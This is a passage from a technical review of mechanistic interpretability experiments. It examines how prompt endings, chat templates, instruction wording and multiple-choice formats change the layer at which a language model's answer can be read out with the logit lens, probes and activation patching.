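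Their remedy was to begin the model's reply for it with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". This raised the average accuracy across fourteen benchmarks for all eight text models they tested, by 1.8 to 25.9 points. On MMLU, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy rose from 34% to 72% with the prefix and to 70% with an instruction in the prompt instead. For Ministral-8B, the prefix raised the score from 62% to 64%, but the instruction lowered it to 57%. The scorer compared only the option letters in all these tests, so the prefix must have changed how the model ranked them, as the reasoning phrase did in the vision-language study.

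For the step-by-step ending, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran the closest text experiment in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They gave five models questions with two possible answers and ended each prompt with "Let's think step by step:". They trained probes on the activations at the colon, before any reasoning, to predict the model's eventual answer. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

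The best probes scored at least 0.99 in every model on the anachronism task, but between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction. Written reasoning also helped most on logical deduction, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%. Both reasons for a missing answer therefore seem to apply. On anachronisms, the answer is already decodable at the colon, before the model writes its explanation, while on many deductions the model probably hasn't computed it yet.

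A logit lens could miss the answer in both cases. When Cox and colleagues applied the output layer to the directions their probes had found, they mostly saw general concepts such as "impossible" instead of option labels. Adding these directions to the model's states while it reasoned often flipped its answer. But Cox and colleagues also added the directions at the tokens where the model stated its answer, so the flips don't show that the state at the colon had determined the answer.

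The next-token explanation and the effect on accuracy hold reasonably well for text models. It is less certain that the layer profile does, because none of these text experiments compares two prompt endings layer by layer. The evidence that the gap widens in later layers comes from one vision-language model tested on 400 questions.

### What the final position does when the answer comes next

An answer prefix may not only reveal an answer but also cause the model to bring it to the final position. *Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2025) makes this plausible with results from prompts that end just before the answer.

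Their prompts combine a context, such as a short story, with a request, such as a question about it. Suppose the donor run has a story about Alice in London and asks for the city, while the recipient run has a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the main character. The experimenters patch the residual stream at the final position, one layer at a time. In Pythia-2.8B, a 32-layer model, the output depends on the layer in three ways:

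| Layer patched | Output | What the patched state carries |
|---|---|---|
| Before 13 | "Bob" | Nothing that changes the answer |
| 15 to 16 | "Paris" | The donor's request, but not its story |
| After 27 | "London" | The donor's finished answer |

"Paris" answers the donor's question using the recipient's story, so it is not the right answer to either prompt. Variengien and Winsor call this request-patching, and conclude that middle layers at the final position process the request while later layers retrieve the answer from the context. A recovery score that compares only "London" with "Bob" would miss the "Paris" stage.

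The experiment covered 18 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon and Llama 2 families, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, and 15 tasks including translation and code. Variengien and Winsor kept the 106 combinations of model and task with accuracy above 70%. In 98 of them, the model gave the mixed answer at least 70% of the probability it normally gives a correct answer. Most of the exceptions were large models on a simple pattern-copying task, where the two stages may overlap.

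If retrieval happens at the position that has to produce the answer, then adding "Answer:" changes how the model routes information as well as what we measure. The model may retrieve "Rome" only at "is", and not at the bare question mark, where the answer doesn't have to come next. Request-patching doesn't test this directly, because all of its prompts end where the answer comes next.

The wording of the answer prefix also matters. In the basic version of the story task, the prompt ends with words that repeat the question, such as "The story takes place in", so a patch at the last word may carry a request that the model took from the prefix. The Pythia result above avoids this problem because it uses the same prefix, "The answer is", for every question, so the request has to come from the question. Only the larger models could do this version of the task. A comparison of small and large models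 on the basic version could therefore confuse the effect of model size with help from the prefix.

The model does not necessarily do the computation at the layers in the table. In a blog post about the study, Alexandre Variengien stresses that the patches change only the final position. The model may put the request together at the question's positions and copy it to the final position at layer 15. The division into stages is also less clear inside the layers. In Pythia-2.8B, the sets of components that contributed most to the answer overlapped by only 18% on average between prompts, and some attention heads fetched the city only when it had one particular name. All the answers were single tokens, and each request asked for one attribute, so the study did not test longer answers or more complex questions.

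### The chat template supplies the real ending

Before a chat model receives a user's message, software wraps it in a template that adds markers to close the user's turn and open the assistant's. The last token of the prompt therefore comes from the template, not the user. *DUET* (2026), a study of training methods, reproduces the templates it used for Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, which end the same message with different markers. If an experimenter compares readout layers between the two families at the final position, the prompt endings differ even when the question is identical.

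Settings can also change how the prompt ends. When a user switches off Qwen3's reasoning mode, the template adds an empty reasoning block. *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026), which uses chat models to represent texts, ends its messages with "Answer in one word." and takes the answer from the template's final token. For Qwen3, that token is the line break after the empty block.

An "Answer:" at the end of the user's message is therefore no longer at the end of the prompt. It may still affect the model's output, but several template tokens separate it from the reply. To put the prefix directly before the answer, the experimenter has to place it in the assistant's turn, as Cappelletti and colleagues did.

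Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compared states before and after these template tokens in 15 chat models. They trained classifiers to detect harmful requests from the state at either the last token of the user's instruction or the last token of the template, by which point the model has read the complete request. To find out what the classifiers detected, they used requests that one model refused and another answered. A score that depends only on the request can't match both models' decisions in these cases.

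At the last token of the instruction, the scores were largely independent of whether the model went on to refuse, but at the last template token they tracked whether it did. A few template tokens, identical for every request, separate a state that mostly describes the request from one that also reflects the coming reply. Mishra and colleagues studied refusals instead of factual answers, but the same could easily apply to the Colosseum question. Readings at the user's question mark and at the end of the template would then differ for reasons unrelated to the question's difficulty.

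### Scoring whole answers where the model would write them

One remedy is to score complete answers by teacher forcing. The experimenter appends a candidate answer to the prompt, runs the model on the whole text and adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $a$ with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_T$, Niu and colleagues use the score

$$S_x(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(a_t \mid x, a_{<t}),$$

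where $a_{<t}$ stands for the answer's tokens before $a_t$.

Teacher forcing doesn't remove the effect of the ending by itself. Scoring "Rome" directly after the question mark still asks how likely "Rome" is as the next token. The candidates need to include the words that the model would naturally write first. If they are "The capital is Rome" and "The capital is Paris", the terms for the shared words cancel, and only the last token matters:

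$$S_x(\text{…Rome}) - S_x(\text{…Paris}) = \log P(\text{Rome} \mid x, \text{The capital is}) - \log P(\text{Paris} \mid x, \text{The capital is})$$

The comparison now takes place at "is", where the model produces the answer. The opening words act as an answer prefix, so they should be words the model would plausibly have written.

The vision-language study shows how badly chosen candidates can mislead. When its experimenters scored the full text of each option, averaged over its tokens, accuracy was 52.3% in the direct condition and 55.4% with the reasoning phrase. The phrase no longer lowered accuracy, but mainly because the direct score had dropped by 28 points. The full text of an option may be an unnatural way to start a reply after a list of lettered options, and some texts are more likely than others whatever the question. Similar scores under two endings are therefore weak evidence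 that the scoring method works.

The experimenter can also let the model write its own reply and measure at the token just before the answer. The lens, probes and patching all work there. Finding the answer automatically sometimes fails, as it did for 215 of the 4,241 replies in the vision-language study. Patching also requires matching positions in the donor and recipient runs. If the model reasons first, the answer may already be in the text, so the measurement could pick up the model copying it from there.

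The simplest fix for the France and Colosseum questions is to start both replies with "The capital is" in the assistant's turn and measure at "is". If "Rome" still settles seven layers later than "Paris", a difference in endings cannot be the reason.

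## How do command words and question wording change the layer?

The France and Colosseum questions still differ in the rest of their wording when they have the same ending. The experimenter could also have written "Name the capital" or "Tell me the capital" instead of "What is the capital". A command word near the start can also change the states within the question, which an ending cannot do.

### Where a keyword stops mattering

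A direct way to find out how long a model depends on a command word is to swap that word's state. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* does this with short prompts that contain every fact needed for the answer. One prompt lists "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", asks for the value of one field, and ends in "Answer:". The donor and recipient prompts differ only in the field they request. The experimenters replace the residual stream at that keyword, one layer at a time, and count how often the model switches to the donor's answer. For $N$ pairs of prompts, the flip rate at layer $\ell$ is

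$$\mathrm{FlipRate}_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{patched answer}_n = \text{donor's answer}_n\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a switch and 0 otherwise.

In three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the flip rate stays high up to a certain depth and then drops to almost zero. The depth at which the rate drops is informative, whereas the architecture largely fixes both ends of the curve. A patch before the first layer is equivalent to typing a different keyword, and a patch after the last layer is too late to affect the answer. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* calls the depth of this change the onset and describes it as the point where the model stops reading the instruction and starts carrying it out. A more cautious description is that the necessary information from the keyword has reached other positions by then.

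To locate the drop, the experimenters fit a step to the curve. They try every split into an earlier and a later group of at least two layers each, and keep the one with the smallest total squared deviation from the two group averages. This method returns a layer however gradual the decline is. For example, if a six-layer model has flip rates of 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.0 (invented numbers), the squared error is 0.147 for a split after layer 3 and 0.175 for a split after layer 4. The method therefore reports layer 3, although half the answers still flip at layer 4.

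In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the last token before the reply had an effect only after the onset, and the effect was weaker than that of patching the keyword. The delay is plausible, but the weaker effect is harder to accept, because a patch at the true final position always transfers the donor's whole output by the last layer. The last-token curve should therefore end about as high as the keyword curve begins. Its lower peak may mean that the patch was applied before the last layer or at a token slightly before the final one.

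As a control, the experimenters patched tokens from the facts instead of the keyword, and no answers flipped at any layer. In the published examples, though, the facts are identical in both prompts and come before the keyword, so under causal attention their states are identical too. Patching them replaces each state with a copy of itself, which can't change the answer.

The paper also tests two-step instructions, such as a prompt that lists "color: indigo" and "animal: camel" and asks for the first letter of the selected field's value. The onset came at about the same layer as for one-step instructions. But the swapped word, "color" or "animal", matters only for the first step, so this result doesn't rule out two-step questions resolving later. Once another position has picked up "color", the model can find "indigo" and extract the "i" in later layers without reading the keyword again. The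 equivalent patch on the Colosseum question would swap "Colosseum" for another landmark. It would show when the model no longer depends on the landmark's name, which could be well before it reaches "Rome".

### Why an early patch can have no effect

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, patched the position where the answer begins in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Rana asked the model for one-word answers and sometimes added a ban such as "Do not use the word 'Paris' anywhere in your answer." The model often used the banned word anyway. For 250 prompts with a ban, Rana replaced the state at the answer position with the state from a run without the ban. If the original state carries the ban, replacing that state should change how likely the model is to say the banned word.

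At layers 0 to 17, the patch changed the forbidden word's probability by less than one percentage point. The ban could still reach the answer position before layer 18 because, as Rana points out, later layers can read the instruction from other positions. If the answer position already held the ban at layer 10, a patch there could remove it and still have no effect, since seventeen more layers can attend to the ban earlier in the prompt and restore it.

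The same reasoning may explain the delay at the last token in the Llama experiment. When the last token is patched before the onset, later layers can still read the original keyword at its own position, which would undo the patch.

A researcher could test whether the state at the answer position contains the ban by patching that state and also blocking the position's attention to the ban in all later layers. If the patch has an effect beyond that of the block alone, the state contained the ban. Rana did not run this test.

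The patch had an effect from about layer 18. When the model had obeyed the ban, restoring the state from the run without it raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 38 percentage points. When the model had disobeyed, the patch lowered that probability by up to 15 points. This drop partly reflects the choice of prompts. Rana included words that the model was unlikely to use without the ban, and when it broke the ban on such a word, the ban's mention of the word had usually made it more likely. The 38-point rise comes from layer 27, where the patch restores the output of the run without the ban, so that figure is not evidence about depth.

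Patching one layer at a time can also make a layer look unimportant. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo-2 models on a query, such as the name of an animal, with a filler token in place of the instruction. The filler's state was replaced with the state from the last token of a real instruction. Patching two layers together improved the right answer's rank by more than the two separate improvements combined. When the instruction was to say whether an animal can fly, patching layers 3 and 7 of the 1-billion-parameter model together worked well, but patching either one alone worked much less well. This is perhaps because the query's tokens take in information from the instruction at several layers. A patch at layer 7 would then come too late for the layers before it, while a patch at layer 3 would lack what the instruction's last token normally gathers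 by layer 7.

Rana's logit lens readings show how adding an instruction not to use a word can change the readout layer. For words the model was very likely to use, the forbidden word emerged between layers 22 and 27, with or without the ban. When the model obeyed, the word's probability peaked around layer 25 and fell to 22% at the last layer, compared with 93% without the ban. When the model disobeyed, the final probability was 86%, compared with 94% without the ban. A rule that picks the first layer where the word's probability exceeds a low threshold could therefore give much the same layer for "Paris" with or without the ban, although the model usually outputs "Paris" only without it.

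### How far do synonyms move the layer?

The most direct evidence on synonyms is a small pilot study posted on an online forum. It tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, another 28-layer model, on 44 words with the commands "repeat the following word" and "echo the following word". Through the logit lens, the word to be copied usually emerged at layer 22, but it emerged slightly later with "echo", at layer 22 for 15 words and layer 23 for 17. The shift is about one layer, and the pilot does not estimate how much the layer would vary by chance between two equally natural commands.

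After the word emerged, the lens's top token sometimes lost a leading space or changed from "Dog" to "dog". A settling-layer rule that treats these as different tokens would report a later layer because the spelling changed. An experimenter can avoid this by summing the probabilities of all acceptable spellings at each layer.

The pilot also compared the states at the last token under the two commands. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, fell steadily from 1 to 0.87 through the layers, even though the model gave the same response. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave six models the same texts or images with different questions, and the distance between the states at the final position also grew almost continuously with depth. Because the distance grows gradually, it doesn't identify the layer where a wording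 takes effect.

Rewording sometimes changes the answer as well. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked Llama-3.2-3B to count the word "apple" in a list that contained it ten times. The table shows the top-ranked number in the logit lens before and after layer 26 of 28 for five versions of the request.

| Version of the request | Before layer 26 | After layer 26 | Model's answer |
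|---|---|---|---|
| Original, "Count the number of times…" | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| "How many" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| List placed first | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| "Tally" | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Simplified | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Two versions produced the right answer, 10, but at different depths. With "how many", 10 was already the top number before layer 26, while with "tally" it took the lead only after that layer. With the original request, 10 also led before layer 26, but the layer's MLP then replaced it with 14, so the first appearance of the right answer would be misleading. Removing the MLP's output moved the model towards the right answer, so the MLP helps cause the error. Venkatesh tested one prompt per version, which is enough to show that such shifts happen but not how large they usually are.

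Venkatesh also trained a linear probe on the original request with lists of different lengths. The probe recovered the count almost perfectly from the first layer onward, which Venkatesh takes as evidence that the model encodes the count and fails to output it. But each extra "apple" makes the prompt one token longer, so the probe may have been detecting the prompt's length.

A second informal forum study found much larger shifts. It compared requests such as "Can you pass the salt?" with questions about ability such as "Can you lift this rock?", using BLOOM-560m, a small multilingual model. The experimenter patched activations between the two kinds of sentence and looked for the layer that added most to the change in output. The results depended on the language:

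| Language | Layer of the request peak | Layer of the ability-question peak |
|---|---|---|
| English | 9 | 20 |
| Chinese | 14 | 14 |
| Chinese and English mixed | 20 | 20 |
| Shanghainese and English mixed | 21 | 20 |

The request peak moved twelve layers, while the ability peak stayed at layer 20 except in Chinese. The study suggests that the model needs more layers to resolve mixed languages before it can recognise a request. That may be true, but a little noise could easily move the English baseline peak, because the model's predictions for the two kinds of sentence differed less than a quarter as much in English as in mixed Chinese and English. Translation also changes the number and order of tokens, and the Shanghainese request for help uses a different construction. Because the study used only a handful of sentence pairs, the twelve-layer shift is best treated as a hypothesis.

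### When a completion becomes a question

Some changes of wording affect the model's answer far more than swapping in a synonym does. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) repeated an earlier study of how models choose between a fact learned in training and a false statement in the prompt. A typical prompt reads "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can complete it with "Apple", the correct answer, or copy "Google" from the prompt.

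Replacing the second sentence with the question "What company developed iPhone? Answer:" raised the share of factual answers in GPT-2 small from 5% to 50%. Replacing "Redefine" with another opening word, such as "Review" or "Assess", had little effect, with shares between 2% and 6%. The question also made the average logits of the two answers almost equal in GPT-2 small and put the factual answer ahead in Pythia 6.9B. Llama 3.1 8B changed least.

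Dotsinski and colleagues attribute this mainly to repetition. The original prompt repeats the start of a sentence word for word, so the model can finish it the same way as before, while the question makes copying harder. This explanation is reasonable, but the question version also adds an answer prefix and uses a partly different set of facts, so the experiment can't show how much each difference contributes to the change.

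These results concern which answer wins, and they don't establish that either answer becomes readable at a different layer. Dotsinski and colleagues applied the logit lens at each layer and found that the question lowered the logit of the false answer, especially in the earlier layers of GPT-2 and Pythia. But they did not estimate a readout layer for each wording.

A change in the balance between answers can still make the readout layer appear to change. If the readout layer is the first one where "Apple" outranks "Google", then weakening "Google" will move it earlier, even if "Apple" builds up exactly as before. Analysing only the prompts that a model answers correctly, as experimenters often do, can have a similar effect. In GPT-2 small, that would keep about one in twenty of the completions and half of the questions, and the few facts answered correctly under both wordings may be unusually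 easy. Comparing the same facts under both wordings, and plotting each answer's logit separately, avoids both problems.

### Measurement nuisance or a different way of answering?

If a change of wording moves the readout layer of the same answer, there are two possible explanations, as with a change of ending. The new wording may only make another opening word or spelling outrank the answer for more layers, or it may change how the model produces the answer, for example by using different components or using the same ones less strongly.

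Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, argue that instructions mainly affect how a model expresses information. They gave models from three families yes/no tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. They put the instruction before the sentence, put it after the sentence, or replaced it with four solved examples. They call what happens at the sentence's tokens "processing" and what happens at the reply's tokens "production". They trained linear probes on both to recover the correct judgement.

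Across the three prompt layouts, probe accuracy varied by at most 0.7 percentage points either way at the sentence's tokens and 2.2 points at the reply's tokens. It peaked around layer 15 for the sentence and layer 17 for the reply. Probe accuracy at the reply's tokens had a correlation of 0.62 with the models' own accuracy, compared with −0.15 at the sentence's tokens.

Waldis and colleagues then blocked attention to the instruction, which lowered the models' accuracy by 4 points when they blocked it only for the sentence's tokens and by 58 when they blocked it for every later token. In both cases, the probe lost only 0.8 points at the sentence's tokens. This is good evidence that the models can encode the sentence in much the same way without seeing the instruction.

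It is weaker evidence about how instructions change the way models produce a judgement. With the instruction first, the models' average accuracy was about 66%, so a 58-point drop leaves about 8%, well below the 50% or so expected from guessing "yes" or "no". Most of the replies must therefore have been something other than a plain yes or no, because the models no longer had access to the instruction's request for one. The correlation of 0.62 may also be partly circular, since a probe on the reply's tokens can detect the "yes" or "no" that the model has just written. Consistent with this, the probe agreed most with the models' behaviour in the earliest layers, where a token's state is still close to the word itself.

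The work on instruction vectors gives a more specific account of how wording could matter. An instruction vector is the state at the last token of an instruction, which summarises the task before the model has read the query. Bigoulaeva and colleagues wrote 200 rephrasings of each of four instructions, such as one asking for an adjective's antonym. A linear probe on these vectors told the tasks apart with over 98% accuracy, so rephrasing an instruction doesn't seem to make it look like a different task. (The rephrasings may share telltale words such as "opposite", which would make the probe's job easier.)

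Bigoulaeva and colleagues also traced which attention heads connect the instruction to the answer. The active heads were similar across tasks in the first layers and differed more in later ones. They conclude that instruction vectors act as circuit selectors, meaning the vectors determine which later components handle the query. If two wordings produce slightly different vectors, later layers could process the same query differently.

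Wording can also change where the summary forms. One instruction had two sentences: "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'." The full stop after the first sentence had more strong paths to the answer than the final one. An experimenter who always measures at the end of the instruction could get a weaker signal just because the instruction has two sentences.

The best evidence for a real change comes from Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. They found that changing the prompt could change Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the same set of antonyms by a factor of four. They also looked for attention heads whose output, read through the logit lens, describes the task. In a prompt asking for the capital of Japan, for example, some heads produce words like "city" before others retrieve "Tokyo".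 On average, 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction or a list of examples.

Prompts that led to right answers activated these heads more strongly. Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' output over successful prompts, scaled it up and inserted it into failed prompts, some of which then led to the right answer. Wording can therefore affect the answer by changing how strongly a model represents the task. The heads recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task.

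These heads are only part of the mechanism. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) examined function vectors, which are combined head outputs that make a model perform a task without being told to. It found that models use different, partly overlapping components for instructions and examples. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' result, because they selected only heads whose output can be read as a description of the task.

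Yang and colleagues did not measure readout layers, but a simple calculation shows how a weaker task signal could delay readout. Suppose the logit of "Rome" starts at 0 and each layer from layer 18 onward adds 1 to it, while a competing word's logit stays at 5. "Rome" takes the lead at layer 23. If a different wording reduces each layer's contribution to 0.7, "Rome" takes the lead at layer 25. The model builds up the answer more slowly with the second wording, so the delay isn't just an artefact of the lens. But the computation hasn't moved two layers deeper, because the same layers do the same kind of work in both cases.

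### What would tell the explanations apart?

Patching between wordings can help explain the one-layer difference in the lens in the "repeat" and "echo" example. The experimenter could insert the final-position state from "repeat the following word: cat" into a run of "echo the following word: dog", one layer at a time, and find the first layer from which the model outputs "cat". Doing the same with the state from "echo the following word: cat" gives a comparison with no change of command. If "cat" starts to transfer one layer later from the "echo" donor, the two commands probably bring the word to the final position at different depths. If it starts to transfer at the same layer from both donors, the difference in the lens is more likely to come from how easily the output layer can decode the state.

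A repair test could identify the components responsible by inserting the task heads' outputs from the faster wording into a run with the slower one, then measuring the readout layer again. If the readout now happens at an earlier layer, those heads account for at least part of the delay. Yang and colleagues have shown that this kind of intervention can restore right answers, so the test would only need to add a measurement of the readout layer.

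Some of the difference between two wordings may be a constant shift that affects every question equally. Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that adding one fixed vector to every state explains more of the change between two prompts than any more complicated transformation they added to it. A fixed vector can make "The" more likely for both France and Italy, but it can't distinguish between them. An experimenter could estimate this vector on one set of questions, subtract it at each layer on another set, and reapply the lens. If the two wordings then give the same readout layer, the model probably builds up the country-specific part of the answer at the same depth under both. The shift may still matter, since Cheng and Kriegeskorte could change a model's behaviour substantially by adding it.

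They also report that transformations fitted to one version of a prompt still mostly work when the prompt is reworded. This suggests rewording usually changes the state less than asking a different question does, although even a small change can alter which token comes first.

A large change in a layer's activations does not show that the layer affects the answer. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) tests for an effect by taking the five layers that a system prompt changes most and the five it changes least, and replacing each set's activations with those from a run without the system prompt. It then compares how much each replacement alters the model's code-writing. This comparison favours the most-changed layers, because replacing activations with nearly identical ones will rarely do much. A stricter control would give the least-changed layers activations that differ from the originals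 by as much as those in the most-changed layers, for example by taking them from an unrelated prompt. If the most-changed layers still had a larger and more specific effect on the answer, that would be much stronger evidence that the wording acts through them.

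## Does the required form of the answer change the layer?

Suppose a multiple-choice question about the sky lists "blue" as option B. To answer it, a model has to select "blue" and also link it to its letter. Robinson and Wingate (2022) call this linking step symbol binding in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*. An experimenter who tracks "B" through the layers measures when the model has identified the letter, which may be well after it selected "blue". A question that asks for the colour itself doesn't need symbol binding, so it could give a different readout layer.

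### Choosing an option and finding its letter

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) studied three tasks with four options per question: MMLU; HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text; and Colors, a synthetic task that states the answer in the question ("Corn is yellow. What color is corn?"). Each prompt contained three solved examples and ended in "The correct answer is:". OLMo 7B Instruct, a 32-layer model, correctly answered 100% of the Colors questions, 62% of HellaSwag and 54% of MMLU.

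Since Colors requires no knowledge, it mainly tests whether a model can find the letter. Every model in the study could produce the colour word when asked for it directly, but some still failed to give its letter. The base version of OLMo 7B went from near chance to almost 100% accuracy at giving the letter between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps.

To find the layers responsible, Wiegreffe and colleagues patched between two runs of the same question with the options in different orders, so that the right answer was A in the recipient run and, for example, B in the donor run. They used only questions the model answered correctly in both orders, and replaced the recipient's state at the final position with the donor's, one layer at a time. In OLMo 7B Instruct, layer 24 was decisive on both Colors and HellaSwag, and patching at that layer or later made the model give the donor's letter. By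 patching smaller components, they traced the effect mainly to a single attention head in layer 24.

With the logit lens, the right letter's score rose most at layers 26 and 29, so causal tracing detected the letter at an earlier layer than the logit lens did. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the model needs a few more layers to turn the information into high scores for the right token. Attention at layers 26, 27 and 29 widened the right letter's lead, while the MLPs raised the scores of all four letters together.

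The important layers were largely the same for all three tasks, even though Colors only requires copying and MMLU requires knowledge. The layer at which a letter appears may therefore be a poor measure of how hard the question was. If the France and Colosseum questions were multiple choice, "B" could appear at the same layer for both, even if the model needed more layers to work out "Rome" than "Paris".

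Wiegreffe and colleagues also changed the labels, using the same labels in the solved examples. The lens gave these results for OLMo 7B Instruct on HellaSwag:

| Labels | What the lens shows |
|---|---|
| A/B/C/D | The right letter rises, mainly at layers 26 and 29 |
| 1/2/3/4 | The right number rises, and A to D stay negligible |
| Q/Z/R/X | A to D gain some probability, then the right label abruptly replaces them at layer 29 |

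Qwen 2.5 1.5B made a similar switch at layer 23 of 28. For OLMo, the patching results matched the lens results, since patching from a donor run with Q/Z/R/X labels decisively promoted the donor's letter only from layer 29.

Patching with the unusual labels Q/Z/R/X pointed to layer 29 instead of 24, but so did patching between prompts with letters and prompts with numbers, which are ordinary labels. The five-layer difference therefore may not be a delay caused by unusual labels. Reordering the options changes the position of the right answer, while switching from letters to numbers changes only its label. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest in a footnote that layer 24 may encode the position and layer 29 the label at that position. If so, the five layers separate two steps of the same process. Patching between two Q/Z/R/X prompts with different option orders would better test whether unusual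 labels cause a delay.

### Has the model chosen a position or a letter?

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, separates the two by changing both the position and the labels in the donor run. For example, suppose the recipient prompt uses A/B/C/D and its second option is right, while the donor prompt uses Q/Z/R/X and its third option is right. The patched model's answer then shows what the patch transferred:

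| Answer after the patch | What the patch transferred |
|---|---|
| B | Nothing that changes the answer |
| C | The position of the donor's right option |
| R | The donor's letter |

With a method that learns which directions in the state to swap, *MIB* could separate the position from the letter in many layers.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for the choice at earlier token positions. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B school science questions with four options, in prompts that ended in "Answer: (". They trained probes to identify the correct option from the line break after the last option and from each token of the answer prefix. In the training prompts, the third option was always C, so a probe could have learned either the correct option's position or its letter. To find out which, they shuffled the labels and tested the same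 probes again.

At the line break, the probes could identify the position of the right option in middle layers, but not its letter at any layer. In the answer prefix, they identified the letter in late layers. The position of the right option is therefore decodable before the model processes the word "Answer", and a search for the letter at the final position would miss this earlier signal.

Wong and colleagues also found a direction, at the line break after each option, that distinguishes right options from wrong ones. When they used it to mark a different option as right, the model moved towards that option's letter, with recovery scores of 0.75 to 0.87 in Llama and 0.38 to 0.45 in Qwen. When they matched options by content instead of by letter, three of the four scores were close to zero and the fourth, in Llama, was −0.28. They take this as a sign that the mark is tied to the letter.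 A simpler explanation for the scores near zero, though not for the negative one, is that matching by content puts the mark on an option that already has it, so nothing changes. In that case, the model could mark an option as right and look up its letter later.

Patching the directions used by the four-way probe had a negligible effect at the line break after the last option and a large effect at the opening bracket. So the choice can be decoded at that line break but can't be causally traced there, at least with this intervention. This may be because the final position reads the marks at the individual options directly.

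### Gathering the options before choosing

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* divides the process differently. It follows the valid answers through the tuned lens in four models, on tasks including MMLU and a sentiment task with the answers "positive" and "negative". The valid answers reach the top ranks within roughly the first half of the layers, and the later layers choose among them. For a set $O$ of $k$ valid answers, the transition layer is

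$$\ell_{\text{transition}} = \min\{\ell : \text{the top } k \text{ tokens at layer } \ell \text{ are exactly those in } O\}.$$

The experimenters checked this by patching the state at the answer position from a sentiment prompt into an MMLU prompt. When they patched an early layer, the model still answered with a letter from A to D. When they patched a layer after the transition, it answered "positive" or "negative". In GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, the change came at about the layer the lens had predicted.

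In Llama3-8B, the lens placed the transition too late. On the sentiment task, "neutral" ranked among the top tokens although it wasn't an option, and on MMLU one of the answer letters sometimes appeared in lower case. The definition requires an exact match, so one unexpected token can delay the measured transition by many layers.

The patch shows when the final position becomes committed to the donor's type of answer, but not when the model chooses among the options, because any letter from A to D counts as an MMLU answer, right or wrong. As in Wong and colleagues' experiments, the choice could already be available at the options by the time the final position commits to a type of answer. The gathered letters may at first be only a prediction of what kind of token comes next. OLMo's brief preference for A to D fits this explanation, because the prompt did not use those letters as labels.

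Models can also favour a default answer until the late layers. On the sentiment task, the lens ranked "positive" above "negative" on average until the last layer in Pythia-6.9B, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B showed an early preference for "A" at layer 20. If the readout layer is defined as the first layer where the right answer appears, positive reviews would therefore get an early readout layer even if the model had not yet classified them. To detect this, experimenters can balance the right answers across the labels and report the readout layer for each label separately.

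### Inferring an answer and putting it into words

The distinction between working out an answer (inference) and expressing it in the required words (verbalization) comes from Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*. In their main task, the model judged whether one sentence follows from another. The solved examples in the prompt used either "true" and "false" as labels or arbitrary pairs such as "cat" and "dog", where "cat" stood for "true".

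In one comparison, the donor run used "true" and "false" and its answer was "true". The recipient run contained different sentences, used "cat" and "dog", and its answer was "dog". The experimenters patched the last token's state in Gemma-7B, a 28-layer model:

| Layer patched | Typical output | What the patch transferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 17 | "dog" | Nothing that changes the answer |
| 18 to 20 | "cat" | The donor's judgement, but not its label |
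| 21 to 27 | Increasingly "true" | The donor's judgement and its label |

"Cat" expresses the donor's judgement in the recipient's words. Mixed answers like this appeared at least 70% of the time in the middle layers for nearly every pair of labels. Three other models, with up to 70 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern, each at its own depth.

The patch might instead have transferred the donor's sentences, and the recipient run might then have computed the answer from them. To test this, Tao and colleagues gave the donor run a different task, such as telling government documents from fiction, while the recipient run kept the original one. The donor's answer to its own task often still transferred, and the effect began at about the same layers. These results varied more between tasks, but they make it likely that the patched state contained an answer and not just the sentences.

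A probe trained on runs with "true" and "false" also worked on runs with other labels in layers 15 to 20, but its accuracy fell to chance in the last eight layers. So a probe can detect the judgement several layers before a label such as "cat" becomes the model's output. The judgement and the label were less clearly separated when the task was to sort news into four topics. In that task, patches in the middle layers often produced the donor's own label or a related word such as "science" or "politics", which suggests that the state was already tied to the natural names of the topics.

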